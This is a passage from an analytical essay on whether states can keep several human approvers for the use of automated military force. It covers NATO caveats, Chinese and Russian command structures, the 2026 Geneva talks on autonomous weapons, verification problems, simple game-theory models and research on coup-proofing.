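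No government seems to have led the resistance in public. Officials told Defense One (2025) that in private meetings some allies wanted stronger responses to incursions, while others wanted to build up their defences first. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, complained that caveats were "holding us back", but opposed shooting down every Russian aircraft that entered allied airspace. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that governments keep caveats because they concern citizens dying or killing in NATO's name. Allies had discussed reducing caveats in 2006, with little result. In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, suggested the more modest aim of making the limits clearer to SACEUR. A commander who knows that one country's pilots must see a target before firing can send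 pilots from another country instead.

By June 2026 the allies expected to approve a proposal at their July summit in Ankara. It would let SACEUR move air defences between countries and set their alert levels without formal approval from each capital. In September the top US Air Force officer in Europe was putting a new NATO air defence plan into effect (Altman, 2026, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*).

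News reports described the June proposal as more power to shoot down drones, but the two powers they specified were for preparing to shoot. Those powers are still useful, because an air-defence battery can't intercept drones if it is in the wrong country. But the arrangement would be a bad model for the use of force at home, where approvers should control whether armed machines are moved or put on alert.

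### Putting the rules into software

NATO also hopes to save time by automating some of the checking. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future methods, plans to feed rules of engagement, legal limits and the commander's intent into automated targeting software. It expects this to let smaller staffs track and validate more targets, and scheduled trials for June, September and October 2026. *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?* (Vanderostyne, 2026), published in a journal of a NATO-accredited air power centre, argues that NATO's command arrangements must match the agility of adversaries who exploit speed and disruption. Vanderostyne, a Belgian officer, favours a unified system for managing battles, with centralised command and more widely distributed control.

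Such software could check every country's caveats in a fraction of a second and offer a commander only the aircraft whose governments permit the mission, so a national veto would no longer require a telephone call. But a software rule can block only what its authors foresaw. Jackson's objection at Pristina depended on a judgement about how Russia would react, and a program that checked only whether British troops could lawfully block a runway might have allowed the order. If smaller staffs also include fewer national officers, governments could formally keep their vetoes but have fewer chances to use them.

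### Why a coup is a different problem

NATO's members veto operations to protect their own interests, such as their soldiers' lives or their relations with Russia. Approvers at home would have to stop their own leader from seizing power. That is harder, partly because an ally that refuses still has its own army, territory and voters, while a judge may have only an office, and soldiers can lock the judge out of it.

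Allies can also tolerate a slow council because they can still defend themselves if it blocks action. Poland said it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission, according to Defense One (2025). A domestic rule can allow interception without several approvals, as NATO does, but if it also let the leader act alone in other cases whenever the approvers disagreed, it would not restrain the leader.

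The silence procedure would be dangerous within a single country. An allied government that doesn't answer has usually decided not to object, but an approver who doesn't answer during a coup may be under arrest. Silence would therefore have to count as a refusal for any use of force against people.

Plans approved in advance can be misused, as happened in Greece, a NATO member, in April 1967. A group of colonels seized Athens overnight by activating Prometheus, an emergency plan that the armed forces had prepared for a communist uprising. Officers who weren't part of the plot followed the plan because the orders looked genuine. NATO's council had no veto over what a member's army did at home, and the colonels ruled for seven years.

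## Whether rivals will automate fully and whether treaties can stop them

The speed objection assumes that at least one rival will let its forces attack without human approval. American and European officials who worry about this usually have China or Russia in mind. The leaders of both countries want fast, obedient forces but also have reason to fear anyone else who might control them.

### Party committees and commissars in China

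China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party rather than the state. In units from the regiment up, a commander shares authority with a political commissar of equal rank, who looks after loyalty and morale. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. The commander carries out its military decisions. In an emergency, the commander may act first but must report to the committee afterwards.

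China's military, the world's largest, formally has multi-party authorization through its Party committees. But every committee member answers to the same Party, and a higher committee can overrule them all, so the committees do not provide a distributed veto. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him, other officers led the army into the city, and a military court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

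Power is even more concentrated at the top, where Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the final say over the armed forces. The commission had seven members in 2022, but by late January 2026 purges and investigations had left only Xi and one general in place.

Timothy Heath of RAND argued in 2025 that the PLA's main purpose is to keep the Party in power, and that political controls make it less effective in battle. Commanders might take over from the Party committees once fighting starts. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so nobody knows how much the committees would slow it down.

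Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used in everything from sensors to command. A 2019 government white paper described it as on the horizon. The PLA has a particular reason to want machines that help with decisions, because its own newspapers complain about the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

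Software might compensate for such officers, but Chinese experts also doubt they could trust it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found worries about poor data, unreliable systems and accidental escalation. Kania had earlier judged a quick move to full autonomy unlikely. Both studies predate the latest AI, which may have eased some of the technical worries.

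### Russia's central command and its drones

Russia has nothing like the Party committee. President Putin commands the armed forces, the General Staff plans centrally, and lower officers traditionally carry out detailed orders. Many Russian soldiers learned only shortly before they crossed the border in February 2022 that they were invading Ukraine.

Most Russian drones still have pilots, although such an army might seem the likeliest to hand decisions to machines. The clearest exception is the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. It also carried a modem for mobile-phone networks, so an operator may have been able to watch or redirect it. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones have struck targets independently in a few cases but that armies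 have not deployed such drones widely. But Swissinfo reported that, before the November talks in Geneva, the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used the fully autonomous weapons under discussion.

One of the most open statements of the ambition to automate fully came from Ukraine, a democracy. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its deputy prime minister, said "We strive for full autonomy" in an interview quoted in Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. Ukraine faces heavy jamming and a shortage of soldiers, which would push almost any government towards autonomy.

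In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an American nuclear strike killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), they considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

### What an autocrat has to fear

In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, and few regular units tried to stop it. Drones may appeal to a ruler who has lived through a mutiny because they would not take part in one.

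An automated army still depends on the people who write the drones' software, hold the keys and send the orders. A plotter in a human army needs many soldiers to go along, but the head of the drone command, a well-placed engineer or a foreign hacker might take over an entire automated force at once. A cautious autocrat would therefore divide the keys among agencies that distrust one another. Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. In the early years of the Soviet arsenal, the KGB had custody of warheads that the armed forces would have fired, and for decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

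These checks protect the ruler rather than the public, because everyone whose approval is required answers to the ruler. They still take time, so a state in which several people can veto the use of force might face a rival that is also slowed by its own checks.

Fear of coups can slow an army in other ways. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that rulers who fear their officers make their armies fight badly by centralising command, limiting realistic training and discouraging units from communicating. But rulers can relax these measures when they are losing. Saddam Hussein did so late in Iraq's war with Iran, and the Iraqi army improved. An autocrat facing defeat might drop the checks on automated forces just as readily.

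Rivals are likely to fully automate missile interception and the last part of a drone's flight, where several armies are already moving that way. They are much less likely to automate the decision to start an operation, which autocrats tend to keep for themselves. In making that decision, a state with five approvers is competing with a leader who decides alone and may well be quicker, but who still thinks at human speed.

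### The road to the Geneva conference

A treaty could in principle ban full automation for everyone. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that the convention dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law.

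An expert group spent three years working on possible "elements" of an agreement and adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair said in a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law (the law of war).

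Because of that narrower scope, a protocol based on this text would probably not apply if a leader sent autonomous drones against protesters. The law of war applies only in armed conflict, and the CCW explicitly excludes riots and similar disturbances.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

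Support grew quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the middle of the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Some of the 98 are probably not parties to the CCW, and being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than wanting a ban.

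### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the conference opened on November 16, diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The table shows what happened to the draft mandate during the week, based on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

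| Time | Task in the draft mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work towards an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

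The conference adopted essentially the last version. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, Jurist reports. This goes slightly further than the group's previous task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the talks, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni expects the coming talks to distinguish weapons the law of war already forbids from those it allows but states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

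Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that talks must also take account of states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States also resisted a binding treaty and preferred voluntary norms, but accounts differ on how much blame it deserves. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian American delegates were looking for a compromise while Russia stalled. Løvold, however, describes both countries as gradually weakening the text.

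In the Guardian's account, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, China and Ukraine were by contrast at least formally supportive of a new protocol or open to one. The same account listed France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although both had joined a 50-state call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

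China's willingness to accept a ban may not restrict it much. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban limited to such weapons would leave China free to build nearly everything else. China also declined to join a non-binding declaration on military AI in February 2026, while describing its own approach as "human-centered", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

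Ukraine could support a protocol without giving up much either, if the rules still allowed interceptors and drones that attack only vehicles.

### Who gains from a consensus rule

Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, just as any NATO member can block one by the alliance. A NATO member's objection stops the alliance from acting, but Russia's objection in Geneva left every country, including Russia, free to build the weapons. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when there is no agreement, so a domestic approval rule restrains a leader only if the weapons stay locked when the approvers disagree.

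The consensus rule also gave Russia most of the bargaining power, because Russia was content with no agreement. The majority kept making concessions to avoid that outcome, and Russia can also block the final text under the new mandate.

Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW and adopt a treaty by majority vote, as 122 states did in 2017 for a ban on nuclear weapons. Docherty told the Guardian that states can negotiate such treaties within 15 months, and dismissed an American proposal to spend five years settling a mandate. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and a treaty without Russia would do little to reassure Estonia about Russian drones. A former American delegate wrote for Just Security that the CCW's advantage is that all the major military powers attend its expert group.

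### Why inspectors cannot count what a treaty bans

Even if Russia signed a ban, other states would struggle to check that it complied. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year and also watch by satellite, because missiles and bombers are large and take a long time to build.

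Autonomy is easy to hide. Suppose a drone finds a target and waits for its pilot to approve the strike. A programmer can remove the wait with a small change to the software, and the drone will look the same. A state could require a pilot's approval for years and then send the changed software to its whole force on the first night of a war.

Inspectors could examine the software on a random sample of drones. If a fraction f of a large force carries the banned version, a sample of s drones will include at least one of them with probability

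1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 5% of a state's drones carry the banned version of the software, checking 60 drones at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. But if the state loads the banned version only after the inspectors leave, they will find nothing however many drones they check. States would also be reluctant to show inspectors the software, since a rival that knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

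Observers also can't tell from watching a strike whether the drone or its pilot chose the target. If a drone hits a lorry after losing its radio link, the drone may have chosen the lorry itself, or its pilot may have chosen it a minute earlier.

A drone treaty could get round this problem with a counting rule like the one in the SALT II treaty of 1979. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, SALT II counted every missile of that type as having them. The drone treaty could count every drone of a type as autonomous once anyone had tested that type in autonomous attacks. Inspectors would then need to identify only the type. But the limit would also cover thousands of drones flown by pilots, so armies that rely on drones would strongly oppose it. SALT II never entered into force, although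 the United States and the Soviet Union largely observed it for several years.

### Limits on numbers, targets and places

Limits on numbers work best for big, expensive weapons such as uncrewed warships and large combat aircraft, which countries can count in satellite images. That method doesn't work for small drones that workshops make by the thousand.

A ban on letting autonomous weapons attack people would cover the weapons most dangerous to a country's own citizens. Investigators might find evidence of a breach in wounds, wreckage or video, but usually only after people had died. They would also have to show that software had chosen the victims, the same problem inspectors face.

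Limits on where drones may go are the easiest to check, because radar can show a drone's position without revealing anything about its software. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from harassing or colliding with one another at sea. They needed no inspectors because crews could see most violations themselves, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. A modern version could require armed drones to stay a fixed distance from the other side's warships, whether or not a person was controlling them.

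### Hotlines, shared records and the 2024 statement

If two navies' drones fire on each other by mistake, a hotline lets their governments find out about the mistake before the exchange grows. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A channel is useful only if the other government answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

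Shared incident records could help rivals resolve disputes about a clash. Each side could publish a short digital fingerprint of its drones' records every day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records' contents, but it would no longer match if anyone later altered them. After a clash, the two sides could swap the relevant records and compare them with their own radar tracks. This wouldn't catch a record that was false from the start, and it would come too late to stop a five-minute exchange of fire, though it might prevent the next one.

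Political promises are another partial answer. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, but Russia had not. The Lima statement had no means of verification and didn't define control. It was probably easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It also doesn't require more than one person to approve a nuclear strike, and an American president can order one alone.

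Trump and Xi appear to have extended the idea in Shenzhen in the week of the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His fuller remarks included the condition that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", where "SI", or superintelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

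The promise is a weak limit on weapons because the word "major" presumably leaves single shots and small engagements to machines. But major actions are also the ones that several people have time to approve. If both countries kept the promise, neither could claim that the other's machines might start a war on their own.

### An agreement that gives approvers time

A state that wants to keep requiring several people to approve the use of force needs enough warning for them to decide, whether or not its rivals adopt the same rule. A treaty can provide some of that warning without anyone inspecting software.

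Suppose two neighbours agree to keep armed drones at least 100 km from their border. A long-range drone flying at 185 km/h from the edge of that zone takes 32 minutes to reach the border, and most short-range drones can't reach it. If radar detects the launch, three approvers have time to look at the evidence and perhaps telephone the other capital. The agreement would do much less against missiles, because a missile flying at 850 metres a second covers 100 km in about two minutes. It would also fail against drones smuggled across the border in lorries. A small country might need a narrower zone on its own side, because 100 km would take up too much of its territory.

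Advance notice of large movements would help too. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American states, governments announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. Russia often avoided the stricter requirements by describing one big exercise as several small ones, and it has since stopped taking part. A rule for drones could make that harder by counting everything that moved into a region in a given month. Satellites could sometimes detect unannounced movements, which would breach the rule and be a reason to call the approvers together early.

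The Shenzhen promise would be more useful if the two governments defined a major action by its size, for example as any attack on another state's territory with more than 50 armed drones. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a person had approved such an attack. But a government that had signed the definition could hardly claim it didn't know its machines would attack on that scale.

An agreement could also require each government to pass a law naming who must approve major operations by automated forces. Each country's own courts and legislators would enforce that law, so a rival's inspectors would have nothing to count. China and Russia would presumably name one leader or a committee that the leader controls. But in a country with independent courts, a president who wanted to end the approval requirement would have to break or leave the treaty as well as change the law.

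## When a state can keep several vetoes while rivals automate

A state that can't get such an agreement has to decide alone whether its vetoes are worth the military disadvantage. The answer depends partly on what its rival does, so a simple game-theory model is a useful place to start.

Suppose two rivals each require several independent people to approve operations by automated forces. If both keep these vetoes, each scores 0. Dropping the vetoes leaves a state worse off by *r*, because its own leader can then seize power more easily. If only one state drops them, it gains a military advantage worth *a* and its rival loses *l*. If both drop them, the military advantages cancel out.

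| This state's choice | Rival keeps its vetoes | Rival drops its vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep vetoes | 0 | −*l* |
| Drop vetoes | *a* − *r* | −*r* |

Suppose *r* is 3. If *a* is 5 and *l* is 6, a state does better by dropping its vetoes whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and end up with −3, although both could have had 0 by keeping them. This happens whenever *a* and *l* are both greater than *r*. People who make the speed objection have this situation in mind.

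If *a* is only 2 and *l* is still 6, each state wants to do what the other does. It is then stable for both to keep their vetoes and also for both to drop them, as it is whenever *a* is below *r* and *l* is above it. If a state thinks its rival will drop its vetoes with probability *q*, it should drop its own when

(1 − *q*)*a* + *ql* > *r*,

which here means when *q* is more than 25%. So two states that would both rather keep their vetoes may drop them out of suspicion.

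If *a* and *l* are both below *r*, a state should keep its vetoes whatever its rival does. If *a* is above *r* but *l* is below it, one state drops its vetoes, and the other keeps its own and accepts the disadvantage.

The same two states can face a different game for each kind of decision. For intercepting missiles, *a* and *l* are probably far above *r*, because seconds matter and an interceptor is little use in a coup. For sending armed drones into one's own capital, *r* is large and *a* and *l* are close to zero. Operations abroad fall in between. States that decide faster have won engagements more reliably than wars, so *a* and *l* may be smaller there than people who raise the speed objection assume.

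The game treats each state as a single decision-maker, but the public bears most of *r*, and a leader who wants more power may count it as a gain. Such a leader will want to drop the vetoes even if the military advantage is tiny, so someone else has to decide whether to keep them.

The game also assumes that both states have vetoes they could drop. China and Russia have none that bind their leaders, so a democracy facing either of them is already in the right-hand column of the table. That democracy should keep its vetoes only if *l* is less than *r*.

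### A race to cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, varies between runs of the model. It is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

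If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams and μ reflects how much capability matters. With full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk, and so does doubling μ, because capability then matters more than anything a team can gain by cutting precautions. In a war, a high μ would mean that geography, stocks and skill mattered much more than the time saved by skipping approvals.

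A state that keeps its vetoes protects its own people from their leader whatever its rivals do. It therefore has a better reason to keep them unilaterally than a team has to take precautions unilaterally, since even a team that takes every precaution can suffer a disaster that another team causes. Wars are also rarely winner-take-all races.

In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to protect it. This may be a reason not to let rivals see how strong each other's forces are, but the teams in the model don't learn whether their rivals have kept their precautions. Learning that a rival has kept its vetoes could bring *q* below 25% and so save an agreement that would otherwise have ended because of suspicion.

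### How much extra risk of defeat is worth accepting

When the rival's choice is already clear, a state can compare two yearly risks. It should keep its vetoes if the cut in the risk of a seizure of power, multiplied by the harm of a seizure, is greater than the risk of a major war, multiplied by the added chance of defeat and the harm of defeat. The largest added chance of defeat worth accepting is therefore

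(cut in seizure risk × harm of seizure) / (risk of major war × harm of defeat).

Suppose the vetoes cut the risk of a seizure of power by 0.4 percentage points a year, the risk of a major war is 2% a year, and defeat would be as bad as a seizure. The vetoes then do as much harm as good if they raise the state's chance of losing such a war by 0.004/0.02, or 20 percentage points. If that chance is 30% without the vetoes, the state should keep them as long as they raise it to no more than 50%.

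These numbers are illustrative, and changing one of them can change the answer a lot:

| Change to the example | Break-even rise in the chance of defeat |
|---|---|
| None | 20 points |
| Vetoes cut seizure risk by only 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Risk of war is 5% a year | 8 points |
| Risk of war is 0.5% a year | 80 points |
| Defeat is twice as bad as a seizure | 10 points |
| Defeat is a quarter as bad as a seizure | 80 points |

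The cut in seizure risk is the hardest number to defend. The 200 or so successful coups between 1950 and 2010 amount to a yearly risk of roughly 2% or 3% per country, but hardly any took place in rich, long-established democracies. If a country's yearly risk is only 0.1%, vetoes can't cut it by 0.4 percentage points. For such a country, the case for vetoes depends on a forecast that obedient machines will make seizures of power much more likely.

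The vetoes could also change how often wars happen. If an enemy sees them as a weakness, the yearly risk of war might rise from 2% to 2.5%. If the chance of defeat also rises from 30% to 40%, the yearly risk of losing a war goes from 0.6% to 1%, which cancels the vetoes' whole benefit. The state can therefore accept only 10 extra points of defeat risk, instead of the 20 it could accept if the risk of war stayed at 2%. But if approvers prevent some accidental or foolish wars and the yearly risk of war falls to 1.5%, the state can accept about 37 extra points. The calculation leaves out the harm of wars that the state wins, so it understates the value of preventing wars.

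### What divided control has cost armies

Most of the evidence on how much a distributed veto weakens a military comes from research on coup-proofing. Both make it harder for one person to use the whole force, but the parallel is imperfect because rulers coup-proof an army to protect themselves from their officers, whereas a distributed veto would protect the public from the ruler.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three gave sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler, built a second army alongside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and each other. They also trained regular officers well. A skilled officer can see how many units it would take to defeat the second army, and recruiting that many makes discovery more likely. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between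 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, still ruled almost thirty years later.

The second armies often had good individual units, but states had trouble using them together with the rest of their forces. When Syria attacked Israel in 1973, its newest tanks were in formations it had held back from the opening assault, including the Republican Guards. The Guards seem to have lost many of those tanks in one attack on the third day. Egypt, by contrast, put its new tanks in the brigades that led its offensive. The Iraqi army's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

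Quinlivan concludes that such forces can succeed in carefully planned operations but do badly when they have to improvise at speed. A sudden attack by a swarm would require this kind of improvisation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to divide control. But much of their poor performance came from keeping the best weapons near the capital and from units not sharing plans. Powell (2017), writing about civil conflict, also argues that coup-proofing causes the most trouble when a leader is reluctant to send the protective units away from the capital. Requiring five approvers doesn't create these problems by itself, but keeping separate forces for home and abroad might, if the home force held weapons that the front needed.

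Coup-proofing also does less harm in war if the enemy does it too. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) found in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that an army fought worse the more its government had coup-proofed it relative to the opponent's. They argue that coup-proofing damages leadership, initiative and coordination between units. A democracy with several vetoes might therefore be at little disadvantage against a rival whose ruler distrusts the generals.

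The way politicians interfere in their armies may matter more than how much they interfere. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011), the dissertation behind *The Dictator's Army*, compared North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. Leaders in all four countries interfered heavily. North and South Vietnam had equal populations and similar levels of development, and the South had enormous American help, yet the North's army fought much better. South Vietnam's leaders generally promoted officers for loyalty and restricted training, command and communication to prevent coups. They treated their 1st Division better, and it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units.

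Two pairs of countries are too few to settle the matter. The 1st Division was also far from Saigon, so the leaders may have treated it better because it threatened them less. Still, Talmadge's comparison suggests that a state could require several approvals with only a modest loss of military effectiveness if it kept promoting officers on merit, trained its units together and let commanders make tactical decisions. Commanders could still make those decisions if approval were required to start an operation rather than for each shot.

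### Whether dividing force prevents its misuse

The benefit of dividing control is uncertain too. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had balanced the army with other armed forces, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist rather than because the plotters struggled to coordinate. If the same is true of automated forces, a lock that requires three people's approval won't be enough unless some armed people also stand to lose if a leader bypasses it.

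De Bruin's later book uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, the risk of a coup attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, though rulers who already feared a coup may have been more likely to create one. The risk rose after the creation of militias and intelligence services, but not after the creation of presidential guards or militarised police. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, warns that rival forces can anger the army into attempting a coup and can turn a failed coup into a civil war. A state would probably be safer appointing new approvers in calm periods and from institutions that officers already accept.

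*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, gives further reason to doubt the 0.4-point cut. It concludes that elaborate coup-proofing gave rulers more time while the underlying risk stayed high. None of this research measures the main danger the vetoes are meant to guard against. De Bruin's book, for example, covers military coups but not self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power.

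A foreign threat can also change the incentives to seize power. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, start from the old problem that an army strong enough to protect a government is strong enough to overthrow it. They point out that a general who takes over must then face the foreign enemy. Suppose a general has an 80% chance of a successful coup, values ruling at 1 and serving the present ruler at 0.4, and loses 0.1 by trying. Losing to the enemy is worth nothing. If the army has a 50% chance of beating the enemy, loyalty is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.30, so the general rebels. If the army's chance is 20%, loyalty is worth 0.08 and a coup 0.06, so the general stays loyal.

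This agrees with Desch's view that foreign threats strengthen civilian control. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, likewise found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler is at risk when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy may build an army that has little fighting to do and can seize power instead.

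This argument is less reassuring when the leader commands machines. A president who arrests parliament already holds office and doesn't have to fight for it, and drones that never desert will be just as ready to fight the enemy the next day. The point about information still applies. Approvers who rely on the leader for information about the enemy can't tell when they are releasing too much force.

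### The war record of democracies

Elected leaders usually need more people's consent to fight than autocrats do, so the war record of democracies is a rough test of whether vetoes make a state more likely to lose wars. Reiter and Stam report in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies have won about 80% of their wars. They give two main reasons. Elected leaders who lose a war may lose office, so they start only wars that look winnable. Soldiers from democracies also show more initiative and have better leaders.

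Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, adds that open debate and officers who are less political give elected leaders a more accurate idea of their chances of winning. If that is right, approvers who ask awkward questions may improve a country's record by keeping it out of wars it would lose. Reiter concedes that a government can't openly debate a surprise attack, because the plan has to stay secret.

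Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, counted the wars again and got similar totals. Democracies won 23 of 28, and the more democratic side won 36 of 51. But Desch doubts that democracy was the reason. Some of the winners were far stronger than their opponents, and some had an autocratic ally that did most of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did against Germany. The data also count the Second World War as one democratic victory, which leaves out the democracies' defeat in 1940. Desch concludes that democracy gives a state no particular advantage or disadvantage in war.

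This dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to keep vetoes, because the speed objection holds only if democracies do worse in war than autocracies, and neither side thinks they do. That is less reassuring for a small country under attack, which can't choose its wars. The data also include no country that had automated its forces.

The campaign of 1940 should worry a state that keeps several vetoes while its rivals automate. Germany was no stronger on paper than Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands together. The Netherlands surrendered after five days and France signed an armistice after six weeks, but Britain survived. All four were democracies, but Britain had the Channel in front of it and a navy and air force that the Germans hadn't destroyed.

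### What makes a slow decision survivable

Distance from a rival gives approvers more warning of an attack, and territorial depth lets a country lose ground without losing the war. Both reduce how much waiting for approval adds to the risk of defeat. A country without much of either can get some of the same protection by having more weapons than it needs and making them hard to destroy.

Suppose a country needs 300 attack drones to stop an invasion, and the enemy can destroy 80% of its drones before the approvers answer. The country must own 1,500 to have 300 left. If it hides and scatters them so the enemy can destroy only 60%, it needs 750. A country that can afford neither the extra drones nor the hiding places has a reason to authorize a response in advance.

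Exempting only interceptors removes the decisions in which requiring several approvals would do the most harm. Each further exemption gives a leader another weapon to use alone. A state should therefore exempt weapons one type at a time and ask how useful each would be to a leader acting alone in its own capital.

Approvers also have to practise, at night and with some of them missing. Drills make them faster and produce a record of how long approval takes. If a leader claims that the rule is too slow for a new threat, a legislature can check the claim against the measured delay instead of taking the leader's word for it.

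Allies can supply warning, weapons and troops while a government decides. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers who have weakened their armies by coup-proofing them compensate with alliances and by seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Alliances are the safer substitute. Desch had disputed that alliances of democracies are more effective in war than other alliances, and Ajin Choi responded in *Democracy and Victory* with evidence that they are. But an ally may have vetoes of its own, and help that arrives after an occupation is much less useful.

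Finally, approvers need their own access to satellite and radar pictures of rivals' forces, so that they know when to meet and don't have to rely on the leader's account.

### The United States, Estonia and Taiwan

The break-even point differs greatly between countries. The table keeps the 0.4-point cut in seizure risk, and the other inputs are guesses.

| Country | Yearly risk of major war | Harm of defeat, if a seizure of power is 1 | Break-even rise in the chance of defeat |
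|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 0.25 | 80 points |
| Estonia | 1% | 1.5 | 27 points |
| Taiwan | 2% | 1.5 | 13 points |

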